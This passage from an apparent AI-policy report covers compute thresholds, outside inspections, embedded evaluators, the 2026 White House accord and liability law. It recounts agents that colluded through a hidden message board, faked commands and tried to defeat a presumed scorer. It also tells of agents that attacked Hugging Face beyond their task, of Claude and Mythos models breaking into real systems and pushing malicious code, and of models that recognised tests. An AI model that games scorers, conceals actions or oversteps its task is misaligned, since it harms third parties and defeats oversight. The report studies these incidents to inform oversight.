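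The early worry was that the limits would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's limit of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. But the higher limit turned out to miss some of the models it was meant to cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high.

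Counting training compute differently would not fix the threshold. California and New York both count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. According to a post by the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee confirmed that Kaplan's figure also includes this later training. A reply pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well be above the threshold.

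The revenue test doesn't close the gap either, because it only narrows the group of companies that already meet the compute test. New York switched from compute to revenue for deciding who counts as a large developer, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, but a company must still be a frontier developer first. A company that earns $10 billion a year but trains every model with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier developer, so neither state requires it to publish a framework or report incidents.

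If the company also has one model above the threshold, it must publish a framework, but the duties that apply to individual models still do not cover its smaller ones. If the agent in the imagined incident had run on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, California would not have required an incident report, even if someone had died.

As methods improve, developers will need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so more models will fall below the laws' compute thresholds. Suppose that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need 10^26 in 2026 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2027. That is well below the American threshold but still above the European one, which the model would fall below in 2029.

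As a fallback, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year and recommends changes, which the legislature can adopt or reject. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the criteria, which include whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Developers can predict whether they will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders have trouble verifying it, given how far their estimates of Claude's training compute were from Anthropic's own figures. Lawmakers could instead cover any large company that develops general-purpose models, however much compute it uses, and then use capability tests to decide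 which models need the most attention.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters see disclosure as a way to learn what to regulate. Brookings presents California's approach as structured transparency first, to gather evidence for later rules without freezing a valuable technology. This is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since incident reports should help legislators rely less on guesswork when they write the next rules. Disclosure laws are also easier to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's bill, according to Particle News, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

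Critics reply that companies support these laws because the laws require so little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Disclosure also doesn't remove the competitive pressure to skip precautions, because a company with a vague framework complies with the law just as fully as a more cautious rival.

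Even strong powers can be ineffective if regulators use them only after an incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a ban can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He would rather regulators specify the safeguards they may demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with a fault. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the legal powers are adequate but that the AI Office lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

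The evidence so far favours the critics on the American laws. SB 53 produced documents that outsiders could check, but it did not require companies to report the kind of incident that most worries people who study loss of control. Lawmakers could fix that by requiring companies to report any unauthorized escape from a test environment, even if nobody is hurt. This would be a small burden on companies and would give regulators the early warnings that the transparency approach depends on. Standards for the frameworks are harder to write, but without them, Illinois's auditors will only be able to check whether each company has kept its own promises when they start work in 2028.

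## Independent inspectors inside AI companies

Illinois will not require independent audits until 2028, but several AI companies already voluntarily let outsiders examine their models and records. The most active is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR explains that it tries to find out whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, whether training has merely hidden worse behaviour, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

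### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models. Ajeya Cotra ran the project and describes how it worked in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026).

METR decided what it needed to know to judge the risk, then wrote a questionnaire. Every question had to be obviously connected to misalignment. For example, METR asked whether any model could think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, instead of English. A model that did so could form a plan without leaving readable evidence. All four companies said they had no such models. METR could not ask open-ended questions such as how a company trained its models, so it had little chance of discovering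 a danger it hadn't already thought of.

METR's contacts at each company passed the questions to their superiors. Lawyers and communications staff checked the answers, and METR received an official response. The companies could then redact anything they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the redactions were settled, the group could talk to more people, who raised many points it had not considered.

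The Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. According to The Decoder, the Frontier Risk Report also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Seven weeks after it came out, hundreds of agents at OpenAI were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face.

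### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test's designers had not realized that some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in.

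METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that ran separately but downloaded software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks noticed each other's activity in the store, and one of them started a message board by creating folders whose names contained messages. About 1,200 agents joined the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

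Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't built one. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their records and find out how the scorer worked. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their chance of passing their own task to run experiments for the group.

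The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The next day the agents used malicious datasets to extract data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own code there. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task but wanted to help their "peers". Until then, people had thought that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

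Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and private reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they analysed it with OpenAI's models, using about $400,000 worth of free access. They warned that these models were often unreliable.

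The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, which excluded both the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had produced the behaviour, why the safeguards failed or whether OpenAI's repairs would work.

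About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. This is a serious problem for inspectors because transcripts are their main evidence. METR could still read the agents' motives because they had not tried to disguise their reasoning, apparently believing that the scorer would not look at it.

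OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The company allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it exposes a basic weakness of voluntary inspection, because inspectors need the company to invite them back.

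Even so, outside scrutiny can improve a company's own work. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company found only while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts led to a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

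### Reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR also checks companies' own conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from any that exists.

In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in October that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion gives little reassurance about the next model. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident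 that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR has also found gaps in how AI companies monitor their own agents.

The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It did not do so, and it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for a second review, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two.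 In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that nobody outside Anthropic could have made from the public version.

### When models suspect a test

Another limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

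Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during an inspection, inspectors will see it cheat on only 0.8% of tasks. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will cheat on 18% of its users' tasks, more than 20 times the rate inspectors saw. The AISI figure therefore means that good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, since a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway.

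AISI deliberately gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, internet access for a hacking test, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

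Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. More tests of the same kind will not settle the disagreement, because the models would score equally well in either case.

A better approach is to study how models behave during training and real work inside the company, where they have less reason to suspect a test. This requires access to internal records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, also points out that many risks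 depend on a company's procedures as well as its models.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. The White House accord they signed also commits them to outside audits or evaluations.

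Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, and the company cannot veto their published analysis. It can require some redactions, however, and it provides equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR staff had been working at the company since August on a study of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and they held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

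OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. They include giving the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Right to publish | Company's right to redact |
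|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff, with access close to that of the company's risk team | Publishes its assessments; no company veto | Narrow redactions of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safeguards | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and records | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
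| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Publishes independently; OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
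| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work progresses; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Anthropic gives METR clearly more generous terms than OpenAI gives Transluce, though Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, without redactions, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps oversee the company.

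The rules on talking to employees are stricter than they appear in the table. For example, an engineer might tell an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions.

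NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might keep an engineer from speaking up at all. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded assessment yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

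Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

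### Publishing evidence or keeping it secret

Giving a few evaluators access still leaves the public with little evidence to judge. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to prove or disprove. For example, an inspector could check a claim that a monitoring system caught 95 of 100 planted violations, but not a claim that a model is well aligned. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to pass them.

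Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists. They would propose explanations for how models behave, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because competitors face legal and social barriers to sharing details in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could draw their own conclusions. Readers could also judge how thorough the evaluators were, which they can't do from a verdict alone. Ideally, Cotra would open almost all AI research to outsiders, but thinks that would be very hard to achieve.

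Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information should stay secret because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anthropic's solution is to let trusted evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's study of research speed, it told METR that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a commercial reason, but people who fear a race between developers would also consider it a safety reason.

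Wider access also creates more targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

AI companies have a strong case for keeping training methods secret, because a rival could copy them directly. The case is weaker for incidents and failed safeguards, since the public can learn a lot from them without learning how to build a better model. METR's Hugging Face investigation is an example, since Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators can.

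Evidence of how quickly AI is improving AI is the hardest to publish, because the data that reveal the danger are often trade secrets. Companies can still release more of it than they usually do. In November, OpenAI published its record of how well its successive base models predicted unseen text. METR used the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Others can check that figure against the same data.

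## The White House accord and the question of who is liable

Inspectors can find a fault in an AI company's safeguards, but someone still has to fix it and pay for any harm it causes. In September 2026, six AI companies promised at the White House to supervise themselves. Liability law instead makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, whatever they promised.

### What the companies promised

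President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the executives as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg, who head Anthropic, Google and Meta respectively. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI. Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord therefore applies to the frontier models that companies train and sell today.

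The text takes up one page, and the signatures take up another. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
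3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

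The accord contains no deadline, penalty or means of enforcement. Suppose an outside auditor finds that a company's monitoring system misses a third of its agents. The auditor tells the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problem. If the committee leaves it unfixed for a year, the company has arguably kept its promise, and the accord gives outsiders no way to object. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, also objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

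The four layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress made independent board committees responsible for hiring auditors and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes the committees but no such public body. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the Enron case suggests the question is a good one.

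### A start or a substitute

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Its defenders mostly claim less for it. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, as reported in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei also called it "a start". The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". On this view, the companies can start now, and legislators can later require whatever proves useful.

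But others may treat the accord as a reason not to legislate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's caution with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an auditor to examine one control on one model.

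The record of earlier pledges supports the critics. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was just above 50%, and most companies scored zero for protecting their model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

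The audits would be more useful if every auditor used a common standard, because readers could then compare companies and easily spot a narrow audit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) showed that such a standard is possible by assessing the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The accord might still have some legal force. American regulators can sue companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised outside audits and never held any would risk a lawsuit. A court might also treat the four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does. But an auditor's report that lists unfixed faults could help someone sue the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep such reports vague.

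### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is the usual basis for claims over accidents. The injured party must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. By this test, a company fails to take reasonable care if it skips a $1 million precaution that would prevent $5 million of expected harm.

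If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have isolated the agents better. It could cite a *New York Times* report, which Basu describes, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. OpenAI could reply that nobody had foreseen hundreds of agents cooperating through folder names, and that one of them had found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. In many states, a court would reduce the damages if it thought Hugging Face was partly to blame.

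Following industry practice would not necessarily protect OpenAI from liability. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard on tugs, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Strict liability requires people to pay for harm they cause even if they weren't careless. American courts apply it to activities that stay dangerous no matter how carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives. If it applied here, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused its losses. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would not have thought to require. This matters in AI because developers know far more than judges about how to make their models safer.

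The main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm from a useful technology while receiving only part of its benefits. A company that gives away a model for medical research might decide the risk isn't worth it. The objection is weaker for models that could do enormous damage than for ordinary ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would create a federal liability rule alongside new government powers over AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, since nobody at OpenAI intended it and Hugging Face was a third party. If the rule applies even to careful developers, it amounts to strict liability for loss of control.

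Misuse is harder to fit under the rule. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen and the model complies, the terrorist intended the result, so the developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Users who are harmed may not count as third parties. Lawyers would also dispute the meaning of "unintended" in cases like Anthropic's, where the company told Claude to hack a simulated target and Claude broke into a real one. The best reading is that Anthropic never intended an attack on that organization, but the final text of the law would need to make this clear.

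Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes tougher rules for a narrower group of systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would treat AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable as abnormally dangerous. Its developers would face strict liability that is also "joint and several", meaning a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

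Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or by making an approved safety case that it is controllable. They could also do so by staying under a compute threshold of at most 10^26 operations, a tenth of Aguirre's proposed training cap of 10^27. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below 10^26, so an exemption at that level would have the same gap as the state disclosure laws.

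### When a company cannot pay

Both kinds of liability depend on the company being able to pay the damages. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. Other people bear the remaining 99% of the expected harm.

Now suppose a $1 billion precaution would halve the chance of the disaster. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm, so the firm should take it. But the firm's own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, so its managers would be spending $1 billion to save $50 million.

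Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. A negligence rule helps only slightly. A firm that took the precaution would owe nothing after a disaster, so it would save the full $100 million, but that is still only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

The problem is smaller for the largest companies. Halving a 1% risk of bankruptcy saves a firm $1 billion only if the firm is worth at least $200 billion. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming for more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, either company would have enough to lose to justify the precaution. But the valuations depend on future profits and would collapse after a disaster, so victims might recover only a fraction of that money. The incentive is weakest for small developers and for harms much larger than $1 trillion.

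### Insurance, near misses and shared cover

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make a company face more of the risk it creates. The table applies them to the same $10 billion firm. It assumes that insurers charge exactly the expected cost of claims, and that the precaution halves both the number of near misses and the chance of disaster. In the rows on punitive damages, a near miss costs the firm all its assets.

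| Arrangement | Expected saving from the $1 billion precaution | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $50 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $50 billion | $300 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for $250 billion | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| Pool of six such firms, each paying up to $10 billion | $300 million across all six | No |
| Punitive damages, 10% chance of a near miss | About $500 million | No |
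| Punitive damages, 50% chance of a near miss | About $2.5 billion | Yes |

Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. An insurer that had to cover $250 billion would charge the firm $2.5 billion a year, or half that if the firm took the precaution. Insurers also inspect what they cover. American boiler insurers have sent engineers to examine customers' boilers since the 1860s.

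Finding an insurer would be difficult. All American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, which has to back every home, car and business policy they sell, so one disaster of the size in the example could bankrupt them all. They also price risks from past claims, and there are none for a loss of control over a superintelligence. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. An insurance requirement might therefore work as a ban on any company that could not find cover. It would be better to debate a ban openly than to leave the decision to insurers, even though supporters of a pause might welcome the result.

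Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts cannot collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil would have them charge developers for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people, some of whom fall ill. Their medical bills might be modest, but the accident shows that the developer released a system that would harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault could do far worse. The court would add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

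This repair is the most promising because it doesn't require anyone to hold $1 trillion. But it depends on near misses being common. In the example, they need to be at least 20 times as likely as the disaster before the precaution is worth buying. The same precautions must also prevent both near misses and the disaster. A developer might instead train its models to avoid small, embarrassing failures, which would leave the large risk in place and remove the warning those failures provide.

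American law would also need to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. In 2003, the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If an AI agent did $10 million of damage, that would limit punitive damages to about $90 million, too little to affect a company worth hundreds of billions. An earlier ruling let a jury consider the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil, but in 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harming people outside the case. It is unclear how these two rulings would apply to a catastrophe that did not happen but could have harmed everyone.

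A jury would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Damages based on the specialists' figure would be about eight times as high for the same accident.

The nuclear industry has long dealt with risks that no single insurer would cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear power site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that total, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost insurers only about $71 million, so operators have never had to make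 these shared contributions.

Sharing the cost of an accident gives each company a reason to monitor the others. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits it with large improvements in safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) draws on this history and proposes strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance. But an AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. In the example, the pool would need 20 firms worth $10 billion each before the precaution was worthwhile to the group.

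A liability cap also leaves the public to bear the largest losses, but removing it may change little. Japan puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. When the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, its owner was covered for ¥120 billion, and compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion. The government had to rescue the company so that it could keep paying.

### Proof, delay and harms that nobody survives

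Even strict liability requires proof that the defendant caused the harm. This is fairly easy when a company admits that its agents broke into a server. It is much harder if someone makes a weapon with advice from two companies' models, a textbook and a free model that a stranger has modified. Each developer can say that the attacker would have succeeded without its help. Under joint and several liability, victims would not have to divide the blame, but they would still have to show that each developer they sued contributed to the harm.

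The developer also holds most of the evidence. Even if a court ordered the developer to hand it over, a small business suing over a hack would struggle to analyse it. METR needed OpenAI's own models to get through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes this too hard for the victim to prove. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

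Courts are also slow. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Florida filed its case more than three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, and trials and appeals could take several more years. These are relatively simple cases, with identifiable victims and records of what the chatbot told them.

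Large cases can take decades. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill. A developer that expects superintelligence within three years has little reason to worry about a judgment ten years away. Liability can still be useful when courts are slow, because companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit before any verdict.

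Nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case after human extinction. The damages would also exceed what any insurer or government could pay. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times the world's yearly output. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $80 billion.

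Liability can reduce this risk only indirectly, by making developers pay for the smaller accidents that come first. Without such accidents, the developers' main incentive to be careful is that they would die too. They might still accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else, particularly if they expect great wealth from success or believe a rival would build the same system anyway.

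## Government power to block a model

A government that can block a model can act before the model causes harm, while lawsuits come afterward. Three bills in Congress would write this power into US law, but the Trump administration has already forced two models off the market without a new law.

### What the government did in 2026

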